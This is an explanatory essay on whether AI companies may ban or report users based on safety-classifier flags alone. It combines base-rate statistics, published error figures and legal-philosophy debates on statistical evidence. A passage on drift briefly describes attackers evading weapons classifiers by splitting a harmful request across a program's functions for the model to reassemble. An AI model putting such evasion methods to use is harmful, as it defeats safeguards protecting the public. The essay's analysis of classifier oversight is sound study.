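# Should a classifier flag alone justify banning or reporting a user of an AI service?

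## What happens when an AI service flags a user?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what people type into them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do this with classifiers, programs that score how likely a message, an image or a whole account is to break a rule. These programs are often language models themselves. When a score passes the company's threshold, the classifier produces a signal called a flag. The company may then impose a sanction, meaning any burden it puts on a user because of suspected misuse, from a refused answer to a permanent ban. In some cases, the company makes a referral, which is an unrequested report about the user to the police or a child-protection hotline.

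The dispute is about whether a company may ban or report a user based on a classifier's flag alone, without separately assessing what the user did. Legal philosophers have long argued over whether a court may hold someone liable on statistics alone, however high the probability. How similar the two questions are depends a good deal on how a flag comes about.

### From a message to a flag

Suppose a woman who looks after a small firm's network asks a chatbot how an attacker would get past the login page of a particular router. Classifiers process her message while the conversation goes on. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published in February under the EU's law on online platforms, describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular types of violation. Several can run at once, each checking for a different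 harm. For uploaded images, Anthropic also uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images already confirmed as illegal. A hash match identifies a copy of a known image, while a classifier has to estimate whether a new message is a violation, which is much less reliable.

The classifiers also check more than the user's own words. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for one of its stronger models, that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected apps. So the network manager could set off a flag by uploading a log file that somebody else wrote.

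A classifier's score leads to a flag only if it passes a threshold the company sets. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also more innocent people, and where the company sets it depends on which harms it fears. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, it blocked almost all biology questions because it feared the model could help someone build a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the classifier is trained on data produced from written rules about allowed and restricted content, and the boundary is drawn to include a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. A user's question about a lab result could therefore be flagged in July and pass in August, even though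 nothing about the user had changed.

A classifier flag is weak evidence of bad intent, and Anthropic and OpenAI largely acknowledge this. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI gives the same caveat about the automated safety notices that users of its GPT-5.6 models may see.

### From flags to an account

Most providers do not judge an account on a single message. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, has published one of the fuller descriptions of how a provider evaluates accounts. Its classifiers assign severity levels to harmful text and images. Other software then scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the pattern is getting better or worse, and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model (trick it into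 ignoring its rules) raise the score.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together to find misuse, such as automated influence operations, that may look like a violation only in aggregate. One question about a router in a month of spreadsheet work is little evidence of misuse, but forty questions, each about a different company's router, would be more suspicious.

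One problem with counting flags is that past flags can make new ones more likely. Once an account has sent many recent requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request it makes to certain models, including requests that have nothing to do with security or biology, and new risky-looking activity extends the period. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company may temporarily tighten its filters for repeat violators, so that the filters flag more, and loosen them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI goes further with its strongest general model. According to the model's safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a version that refuses a broader range of security requests, and the company considers more context when monitoring them.

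This is sensible as risk management, but it makes an account with several flags more likely to be flagged again, so the tenth flag is weaker evidence than the first. A security professional would collect flags quickly under such a scheme, because their ordinary work looks like preparation for an attack. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the companies correct for this when they decide on a ban.

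### Does a person look?

OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) that "trained personnel" assess a flagged account or conversation. They consider the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review, or find a violation. OpenAI says it uses these reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Taken literally, OpenAI's description means that a person looks at every flag.

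Six days later OpenAI updated its *Transparency & content moderation*, which says only that its team "may review flagged content". The Italian edition, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, still said "may" after a revision on 29 July. The April text is about violence and the May text covers every kind of violation, so they could both be accurate if OpenAI sends all violence flags to a person and only a sample of the rest. The word "may" might also just be legal caution, and users can't tell which explanation is right. On child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says that expert human review occurs "only when a classifier flags potential abuse", so a flag is necessary for human review but may not be sufficient.

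When a business builds its own products on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may limit access before it finishes reviewing suspicious activity. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that this can happen once the activity passes certain thresholds, "while activity is reviewed". It mentions human review and warnings only for cases where the business has given each end user an identifier and OpenAI cuts off a single user. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation, and the document doesn't mention human review or warnings for that case.

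Anthropic is vaguer still. In August 2025 it wrote of "a combination of automated systems and human review", without saying which flags reach a person. The overview of its February 2026 report mentions no human reviewers except the trainers who check Claude's answers while the model is in training. Anthropic's wording also varies on how sure it needs to be. Its Usage Policy allows it to act if it suspects that a user may have broken the rules, but its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes acting when it learns that a user has done so, which takes far more evidence. The Hub also gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day. It is hard to believe that somebody read a conversation before each ban, though many bans may have involved no conversation worth reading, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up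 from a country it does not serve.

### What the user can lose

When a service blocks a reply, the user loses one answer. She can rephrase the question, and OpenAI suggests doing so with a narrower scope and a defensive purpose. She may still have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic bills for requests to Opus 5 or 5.5 that certain classifiers, including biology, stop before any output appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

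Instead of blocking a request, the company may hand it to a weaker model. The router question could move from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model, with some loss of quality, until she switches back. That takes seconds, although the same message may trigger the downgrade again. She can reverse or contest the downgrade only if she knows about it. Anthropic at first had a policy of secretly making its Fable and Mythos models less effective on flagged requests about developing frontier language models. It dropped the secrecy in June 2026 after what the software developer Simon Willison called "a huge outcry".

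A warning takes nothing away from the user at first, but it can count against them later. OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a sanction, and Anthropic ties warnings to running thresholds across a business customer's whole account. If a mistaken warning isn't corrected, a second mistaken flag could therefore bring a harsher sanction. Anthropic accepts challenges to warnings by email.

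Users lose time even when a restriction is temporary. OpenAI's cybersecurity restriction on business customers lasts seven days unless support staff lift it sooner. Anthropic also puts whole organisations on hold for "unusual activity", which shuts members out of the organisation even when their own accounts are in good standing. They can ask for a review.

A banned user loses the service and whatever she had built around it. When Anthropic cut off a company called Belo, 60 employees lost access at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, the company received an email about an unspecified breach of the rules and a Google Form for replying. Providers do reverse bans on appeal. In the meantime, a banned user of Claude can log in to export her data or delete her account, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, so a falsely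 accused user can lose her old conversations as well as the ability to start new ones. OpenAI says that it "may" notify users with reasons. A user who gets no reasons has to appeal without knowing what she is accused of.

Bans can also extend beyond the flagged account. OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits getting around a ban through another account, and it also prohibits giving a banned person access. Because such a ban applies to a person rather than a single account, it also depends on the inference that the accounts belong to the same person, which can be wrong. Reversing the ban means finding and restoring every account it affected.

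Reporting a user to the authorities is the hardest action to reverse. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material and some related conduct to the authorities. The user loses the privacy of the conversation and may face a search, an arrest or a long investigation. A company that finds it was wrong can restore an account the same day. It can also tell the police about the mistake, but they will already have the user's name and transcript, and they will decide what to do next.

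### Three meanings of "flag alone"

In the simplest case, a score passes a threshold and software applies the sanction without any review. Real-time blocks and model switches work this way, and hardly anyone would want a person to approve each one. Banning a user this way is much harder to defend.

In other cases, another automated system does the reviewing. Microsoft's published default is for AI models to review a sample of the flagged material and for people to step in only "as necessary". Microsoft says this means when the automated review is unavailable or not confident enough in a complex case. Customers with very confidential data can apply to have human review switched off, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Whether the automated review amounts to a separate assessment depends on what the model is given. A model that reviews the whole conversation and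 can reject the flag does much of what a human reviewer would do, but one that was trained on similar examples and only scores the same sentence again will probably repeat the original mistake.

A human reviewer may also approve a flag without reading the conversation. A company could truthfully call this human review, but the approval adds no information. A reviewer with hundreds of cases in the queue and a screen showing "weapons, 0.94" may end up working this way even if nobody planned it. OpenAI's April statement describes a better practice, in which reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation. Unless someone or something separately assessed what the user did, a sanction rests on the flag alone, even if an employee approved it.

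The question is whether a provider may ban or report someone because a classifier flagged them, without such an assessment. Some arguments are about accuracy: how many flagged users are innocent, and whether reviewing the flags would spare enough of them to justify the cost and delay. Others are about fairness, and these would keep some force even if flags were nearly always right, because a person may have a claim to be judged on her own conduct and to answer the charge before she is punished. The remaining arguments are about incentives: whether people who expect flags to decide what happens to them still have a reason to follow the rules, and whether companies that may act on flags alone still have a reason to improve their classifiers.

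## How often is a flagged user innocent?

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom misuse it. The base rate, meaning the share of users who are misusers, is then 1 in 10,000. Its classifier has a detection rate of 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 misusers. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags 1 in 1,000 innocent users.

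The classifier flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 innocent users, or 9,999 people, along with 900 misusers. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are misusers, is therefore 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%. If a company banned everyone flagged, about eleven in twelve of the banned users would be innocent.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the answer for any set of inputs. In words, the probability that a flagged user is a misuser is the share of all users who are misusers and have a flag, divided by the share of all users who have a flag. With $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate:

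$$\text{precision} = \frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1 - b)}$$

A false positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags 0.1% of innocent users. A company deciding on bans needs to know what share of flagged users are innocent, which here is 92%. It is easy to mistake the first figure for the second, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Some of the inputs matter much more than others. Here is the example service with one input changed at a time:

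| Change | Misusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 10,000 misusers instead of 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would greatly raise the share of flagged users who are misusers, while catching every misuser would barely change it. Even at that rate, the company would still ban 100 innocent people. The simplest way to cut the false positive rate is to raise the threshold for flagging, which lets more misusers through. This can be worthwhile for bans. If a stricter threshold brought the false positive rate down to 0.001% but halved the detection rate to 45%, 82% of flagged users would still be misusers.

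The company can't choose the base rate and usually doesn't know it, since the number of misusers is what it is trying to find out. The base rate also differs a lot between violations. Spam accounts are presumably far more common than people planning a biological attack, so a classifier that is good enough for banning spammers could, with the same error rates, flag mostly innocent people when used to find would-be bioterrorists. Precision therefore tends to be lowest for the most serious accusations.

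### What a second flag adds

Most companies wait for more than one flag before acting. In the example service, the odds that a user with one flag is a misuser are 900 to 9,999, or about 1 to 11. A second flag multiplies those odds by the chance that the classifier flags a misuser again, divided by the chance that it flags an innocent user again.

If the classifier's errors are independent, innocent users with one flag are no more likely than other innocent users to get another. A second flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Of the 900 flagged misusers, 810 get a second flag, as do about 10 of the 9,999 innocent users with one flag. Precision rises from 8% to about 99%.

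False flags on the same user are mostly not independent, because something in the user's work sets off the classifier and the user does the same work the next day. Suppose that half of the innocent users with one flag get a second. Then 5,000 innocent users have two flags, alongside the same 810 misusers, and precision is only about 14%. The second flag now multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.8 instead of 900.

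Requiring more flags may not help either. If the work of those 5,000 people always sets off the classifier, while each misuser still has a one in ten chance of evading it on each check, a rule requiring three flags out of three would catch 729 misusers and all 5,000 innocent users. Precision would fall slightly, to 13%.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, describes a user who may have been flagged by mistake. The poster, tanwe, reports working as a cybersecurity recruiter and pasting resumes into ChatGPT to screen candidates for jobs that involve attacking companies' systems, with permission, to find weak spots. The resumes contained terms like "penetration testing" and "exploit development". OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter, so the recruiter concluded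 that nobody had read the appeal. An OpenAI staff member then moved the case to a private support ticket and closed the thread.

This story comes from the recruiter, and a real attacker could have posted the same one. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what triggered the ban. But if the story is accurate, the errors were almost entirely dependent on one another. Nearly every resume for such a job mentions attacks, so thirty resumes could produce thirty flags that together are hardly more evidence than the first. OpenAI's extra checks on such accounts would make the flags accumulate faster.

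Somebody who opened the conversation would presumably see within a minute that the text was a resume. In terms of Bayes' rule, this review is a second test, and it is valuable because its errors have different causes from the classifier's. Suppose reviewers at the example service clear 95% of the innocent users they look at and confirm 95% of the misusers. The company then bans 855 misusers and 500 innocent users, and precision rises from 8% to 63%. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 10,899 accounts would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one full-time job for a year, and would spare some 9,500 innocent people. That is a strong argument for review, but more than a third of the bans would still be mistakes.

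### Published error figures

The example service's numbers are made up. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some real ones, but the unit counted is queries in one case, pieces of text in another, and images in a third.

Anthropic's figure is the closest to a false positive rate, and it covers the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, a first-stage classifier that takes little compute uses the model's internal activations to screen all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers, which examine the user's message and Claude's answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads only to a second check. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month and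 found that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the previous version.

The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, which could include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Either way, if nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

That rate is very good for a tool that blocks replies, but it would be a terrible basis for bans, because it applies to each query and people send many queries. If each harmless query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a user who sent 1,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Suppose the innocent users of the example service each send 100 queries in a month. The classifier would refuse about 500,000 harmless queries and flag about 490,000 innocent users. Even if it also caught all 1,000 misusers,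 only about 1 in 490 flagged users would be a misuser. In practice, false alarms would cluster on people whose work is close to what the classifier blocks, so the classifier would flag fewer innocent users, but flag each of them more often.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores for the model behind the company's Moderation API, a free tool that developers use to screen text and images. OpenAI published the document in June 2026 but ran the tests in September 2024, when it released the model. The scores cover only text and range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The category for advice on illegal acts involving violence or weapons scores 0.725.

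Each score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of violations in the test set. Because the score averages over thresholds, including many that no company would choose, and depends on how many violations the tester put in the test set, a score of 0.725 doesn't mean that 72.5% of flags are right.

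Even a classifier that matches its written definitions perfectly can flag many innocent users. OpenAI's category "violence" covers content that depicts death or physical injury, so the model is right to flag a violent chapter of a crime novel, even though the novelist has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's biology classifier raises a similar issue because of its deliberate safety margin.

OpenAI's newest figures concern a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Hash matching finds only copies of known images, so companies need a classifier to find new ones. Until recently, sellers of these classifiers published almost nothing about their errors. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies using these tools set thresholds wrongly because they don't know the error rates. Buyers typically can't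 even find out whether a classifier was trained on confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind would presumably be more likely to flag a parent's holiday photos.

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026), published on 16 November, is the first model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model and where the model performs badly. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American hotline for reporting such material, helped to build the classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that this partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. The card also reports detection rates that differ between racial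 groups, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), which summarises the company's announcement, adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 flags instead of 100 raises precision, the share of flagged images that contain abuse, by a factor of 1.9. Precision could have doubled from 45% to 90% or from 4% to 8%, so these figures don't show how often a flag is wrong.

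Three outside companies tested the classifier too. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This measures precision directly, but only for the flags the classifier was surest about. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. That detection rate doesn't measure how many innocent images the classifier would flag.

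The third partner, the video-making service invideo AI, came closest to measuring how often flagged users are innocent. It found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The rest may have involved innocent users or violations that deserved a milder response. If each case was one user, banning on the flag alone would have meant four times as many bans as the company thought right.

Even fal's 72% is a figure for images, and precision for users could be very different. If 72 of 100 flagged images are abusive, and one offender uploaded all 72 while 28 different parents uploaded the rest, precision is 72% for images but about 3% for users. Precision for users could also be higher than 72% if a few people uploaded the innocent images in large batches. A company that wants to know how often it would ban the wrong person has to measure precision by user.

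### Why a test result may not hold in live use

According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI explains in its model card why a classifier's precision on a held-out test set can be very different from its precision on real traffic. (ROOST is a non-profit that builds free safety tools, and a held-out set is data that the developer keeps back from training.) Much of the difference comes from the base rate. Testers need plenty of abusive examples, so they tend to include a far larger share than a real service would have. The example service's classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that was half misuse, but with the same detection and false positive rates, its precision on the service itself is 8%.

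Scores have the same problem. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 94% of the messages that score 0.94 are violations. But a score can only be calibrated for a particular mix of messages. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier on a set that was half violations, and a reviewer sees "weapons, 0.94" on a live message. In that set, a score of 0.94 corresponded to odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of a violation. If violations are as rare in live traffic as misusers are on the example service, the odds fall to about 16 to 9,999, a probability of roughly 1 in 640. A reviewer who read the score as a 94% chance of a violation would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 600.

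Engineers can recalibrate a classifier on live traffic by having people label a sample of it, but the sample must be very large when errors are rare. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, a technical note from the American standards agency NIST, warns that the usual statistical methods estimate a test's predictive value poorly when the sample contains very few positive results. Suppose the example service tested a new classifier on 100,000 innocent users and got no false flags. Statisticians could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is below about 0.003%. At that rate, the classifier would still flag 300 innocent users across the whole service, and a quarter of its flags would be wrong (75% precision).

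When Anthropic ran the first generation of its weapons classifiers on live Claude.ai traffic, the refusal rate was not statistically significantly higher than without them. Anthropic estimated the increase at 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals in every 10 million queries.

Error rates also change after testing, which engineers call drift. A news story about a poisoning might lead thousands of curious people to ask a chatbot about the poison. If that doubled the example service's false positive rate for a week, precision would drop from 8% to 4% that week. Misusers also learn to evade classifiers. Anthropic's testers found that attackers could beat its earlier classifiers by scattering a harmful request across the functions of a program and having the model put it back together. As misusers learn such tricks, the detection rate falls, but the classifier still flags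 as many innocent people as before. At a detection rate of 30%, the example service would have a precision of 3%.

The companies cause drift themselves when they change a model or a rule. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company has since released several stronger models and rewritten its biology rules. Its current classifiers could be much better or much worse. OpenAI's moderation scores have a different weakness: much of the test data never resembled chatbot conversations. The public datasets included tweets, Reddit comments and posts from a white supremacist forum, in which people were writing to each other. OpenAI also notes that the tests don't cover more recent data.

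### How many bans are wrong?

None of these figures gives the share of banned users who are innocent. They count the wrong units, and they measure only the classifier's output, while a ban may also depend on how many flags the company requires, whether somebody reviews them, and how good the reviewers are. OpenAI explained in its EU transparency report for 2024 that the violations that can cost a user an account typically come from manual review. An automated system then counts each account's violations, and OpenAI may close the account if they accumulate. The published error figures would be the same whether the reviewers corrected most of the classifier's mistakes or almost none.

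EU law requires providers to report indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate. The section on these measures in OpenAI's 2024 report describes how the company supervises its reviewers and mentions a 42% improvement in its moderation model, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve on an internal test. It gives no rate of wrongful bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions safeguards against erroneous outcomes but also gives no rate, and refers readers to separate data templates for the figures.

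A company could estimate the rate at fairly low cost by drawing 1,000 banned accounts at random and having people who took no part in the original decisions review the full conversations. If they judged 50 of the bans to be mistakes, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 6.5%. Counting successful appeals would miss many mistakes, because many wrongly banned people never appeal. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says that human raters periodically check the output of its automated systems, which is a similar check at an earlier step. The estimate would still depend on what the reviewers could find out. In a case like the recruiter's, they would see resumes and a request to sort them, and they would have to judge whether the jobs were real.

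## Why do many people refuse to punish on statistics alone?

Suppose a company ran this audit and found that 99% of the users it had banned on flags alone had misused the service. Some people would still object that the company had banned each user for belonging to a group in which nearly everyone is guilty. Since the 1970s, legal philosophers have studied this reaction using a few cases in which everyone agrees that guilt is very probable, but most people still refuse to convict.

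### Three cases

One of the cases is based on a real accident. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour and forced her into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip along Main Street, in the same direction as the bus she met.

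A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false. Smith had arguably done that, but she lost. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reasoned that a private or chartered bus could also have been on the street. It accepted that "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim but held that this was not enough, because proof requires "actual belief" in the minds of the people deciding the case.

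The legal scholar Laurence Tribe simplified the story in 1971 into what philosophers call the Blue Bus case. A blue bus injures someone, there are no witnesses, and the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Later writers have used figures from 70% to 90%, and most of them think the company should not have to pay.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so a spectator picked at random probably didn't pay. If a probability of 50.1% were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators one by one and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium event where only ten of the 1,000 people present bought tickets. There is a 99% chance that John, one of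 the spectators, is a gatecrasher, but convicting him on that figure still seems wrong.

In 1979, Charles Nesson, another legal scholar, described a hypothetical case with a more serious crime. Twenty-five prisoners are exercising in a yard. From a distance, a witness sees one of them break away and hide while the other 24 kill a guard, but she can't tell who hid. A prosecutor who charges any one of the 25 has a 96% chance of charging a killer.

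These probabilities are high by the standards courts use. Seok and Kim (2013) cite a 1982 survey in which the median American federal judge put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 90%. The probabilities are also often higher than eyewitness testimony can support. Enoch and colleagues point out that courts will hold a bus company liable based on the testimony of a witness who is right about 70% of the time. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, doubts that anyone would put the probability as high as 90% after hearing one witness identify a bus. A court that relies on the witness but rejects the 90% market share therefore accepts a higher risk of error.

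Courts sometimes accept statistical evidence. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, partly because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith cautions that the verdict didn't rest on statistics alone, since the logo was also evidence. Enoch and Fisher, in *The Case for Sensitivity*, still find the case law "seemingly inconsistent".

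### Experiments with mock jurors

The psychologist Gary Wells tested this reaction in 1992. His participants read about a Mrs Prob, who sues the Blue Bus Company after a bus runs over her dog. Two companies, Blue and Grey, use the road, and she is colour-blind, so she could not tell whose bus it was. In one version, a transport official compares the tyre tracks with the tyres of all ten buses that each company owns, and they match eight of Blue's buses and two of Grey's. In another, the official uses a matching technique that is right 80% of the time, and testifies that, based on the result, he believes a Blue bus killed the dog.

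Both versions make it 80% likely that Blue is responsible. Participants gave about the same probability for both, averaging 60% to 70% because a few people answered 50%. But only 10% to 20% held Blue liable based on the matching buses, compared with 60% to 70% based on the official's conclusion.

Wells found the same gap with other evidence. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, describes a version in which Blue owns 80% of the buses and accounts for 80% of the traffic on the road. In another version, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away wrote "blue bus" in his logbook ten minutes before the accident, and his entries are right 80% of the time. Participants were far more likely to hold Blue liable based on the logbook.

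Other psychologists replicated the result, now known as the Wells effect. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) added a version in which a computer program draws the conclusion instead of the official. Seok and Kim replaced the dog with a laptop and tested 46 students, but dropped 17 who had misunderstood the civil standard of proof.

| Experiment | Evidence against Blue | Average judged probability | Share holding Blue liable |
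|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Tracks match 8 of Blue's buses and 2 of Grey's | 60–70% | 10–20% |
| Wells | Official's conclusion from an 80% accurate test | 60–70% | 60–70% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks match 8 and 2 | 73% | 30% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Official's conclusion | 75% | 60% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Computer's conclusion | 78% | 54% |
| Seok and Kim | Tracks match 8 and 2 | 75% | 40% |
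| Seok and Kim | Official's conclusion | 74% | 79% |

Wells thought that jurors ask whether the evidence would still be true if the defendant were innocent. If a Grey bus killed the dog, the tracks still match eight Blue buses, but the official's statement that a Blue bus did it is false. Niedermeier and colleagues doubted that jurors reason in such a roundabout way. They found more support for the idea that jurors hesitate when they can easily picture the defendant being innocent. When the tracks fully matched two Grey buses, 25% of participants held Blue liable. The share was 47% when the tracks only partly matched one bus from each company, 80% for the Blue bus and 20% for the Grey one. How easily jurors could picture innocence explained only part of the effect, though.

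In a second experiment, Seok and Kim varied how much a wrong verdict would harm the Blue company. Everyone read about the tracks that match eight Blue buses and two Grey ones. Among those who also read that a wrong verdict would cost Blue little because the laptop was cheap, 90% held the company liable. Among those who read that it would badly damage Blue's finances and reputation, 57% did. Both groups judged the probability to be about 70%. The figures are uncertain, because each group had only 30 people and both shares were well above the 40% in the first experiment. Seok and Kim suspect that their fuller explanation of the civil standard made people more willing to find the company liable. If the result holds up, people are much more willing to accept statistics when a mistake would do little harm.

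### What might be missing

The probabilities are equal in these pairs of cases, so anyone who thinks the different verdicts are right has to find another difference between the two kinds of evidence. Philosophers usually call them naked statistical evidence, which makes guilt probable only by placing a person in a group in which most are guilty, and individualised evidence, which concerns what this person did. But Blue's market share is also information about Blue, so, as Enoch and colleagues note, these labels only rename the problem.

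Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that individualised evidence has a suitable causal link to the fact it supports. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus drove past her, whereas the Blue Bus company's market share neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. A shared cause also counts as a suitable link. In an example from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a drunk taxi driver hits a parked car, and evidence shows that a drunk Red Cab driver hit another parked car nearby the same night. His drunkenness could explain both collisions.

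If the only evidence is that Red Cab owns 60% of the taxis in town, Thomson can dismiss it as a mere fact about market share. But the same notes point out that a 100% share would also be a fact about market share, and it would settle the matter. It is hard to see why 100% should be conclusive and 99.9% worth nothing.

Wells's tyre tracks are also a problem for Thomson's idea, at least if it is meant to explain how people actually react. The bus that killed the dog left those tracks, so there is a causal link. Each company owned ten buses, and a Blue bus was four times as likely as a Grey one to leave such tracks, but most participants still refused to hold Blue liable.

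**Sensitivity.** Enoch and colleagues start with a lottery. You hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be nearly certain you lost, yet most people would say you don't *know* it. Now suppose your chance of winning was one in a thousand, and you checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Newspapers make mistakes, so the chance that you won might again be one in a million. This time, most people would say you know you lost.

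If you had won the lottery, you would still have believed you had lost if you relied on the odds, but you would probably have found out if you relied on the newspaper. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

The test also separates the legal cases. If a Red Bus vehicle had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have identified a Blue one, and the court would not have held Blue liable. But Blue's market share would have been the same, so a court that relied on it would still have held Blue liable. Likewise, a court that convicts John because 99% of the crowd were gatecrashers would have convicted him even if he had bought a ticket.

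But a verdict can fail this test even when it doesn't rest on statistics. Suppose an honest witness sees a man steal a television, but a rival would have bribed the same witness to accuse him if he hadn't stolen it. The verdict is insensitive because the court would have convicted him even if he were innocent, although there is nothing wrong with the testimony. Enoch and colleagues don't claim that knowledge strictly requires sensitivity. They argue that individual evidence fails the test when it is bad or misleading, whereas statistical evidence fails even when it is good.

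Michael Pardo, a scholar of evidence law, prefers a related test called safety, which requires that the verdict could not easily have been wrong. John could easily have been one of the ten people with a ticket, so convicting him isn't safe. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, reply that sensitivity can account for Pardo's counterexamples and question why safety should matter to the law.

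**Normic support.** Martin Smith argues that courts should require evidence that gives a claim normic support, which means that if the claim were false despite the evidence, there would have to be some explanation. If a witness swears that she saw a Blue bus and the bus was Red, something must have gone wrong, such as her lying or hallucinating, or somebody putting a Blue logo on another company's bus. If the evidence is only that Blue owns 90% of the buses and the bus was Red, nothing needs explaining, since one bus in ten belongs to another company. Bare frequencies therefore can't provide normic support, however high they are.

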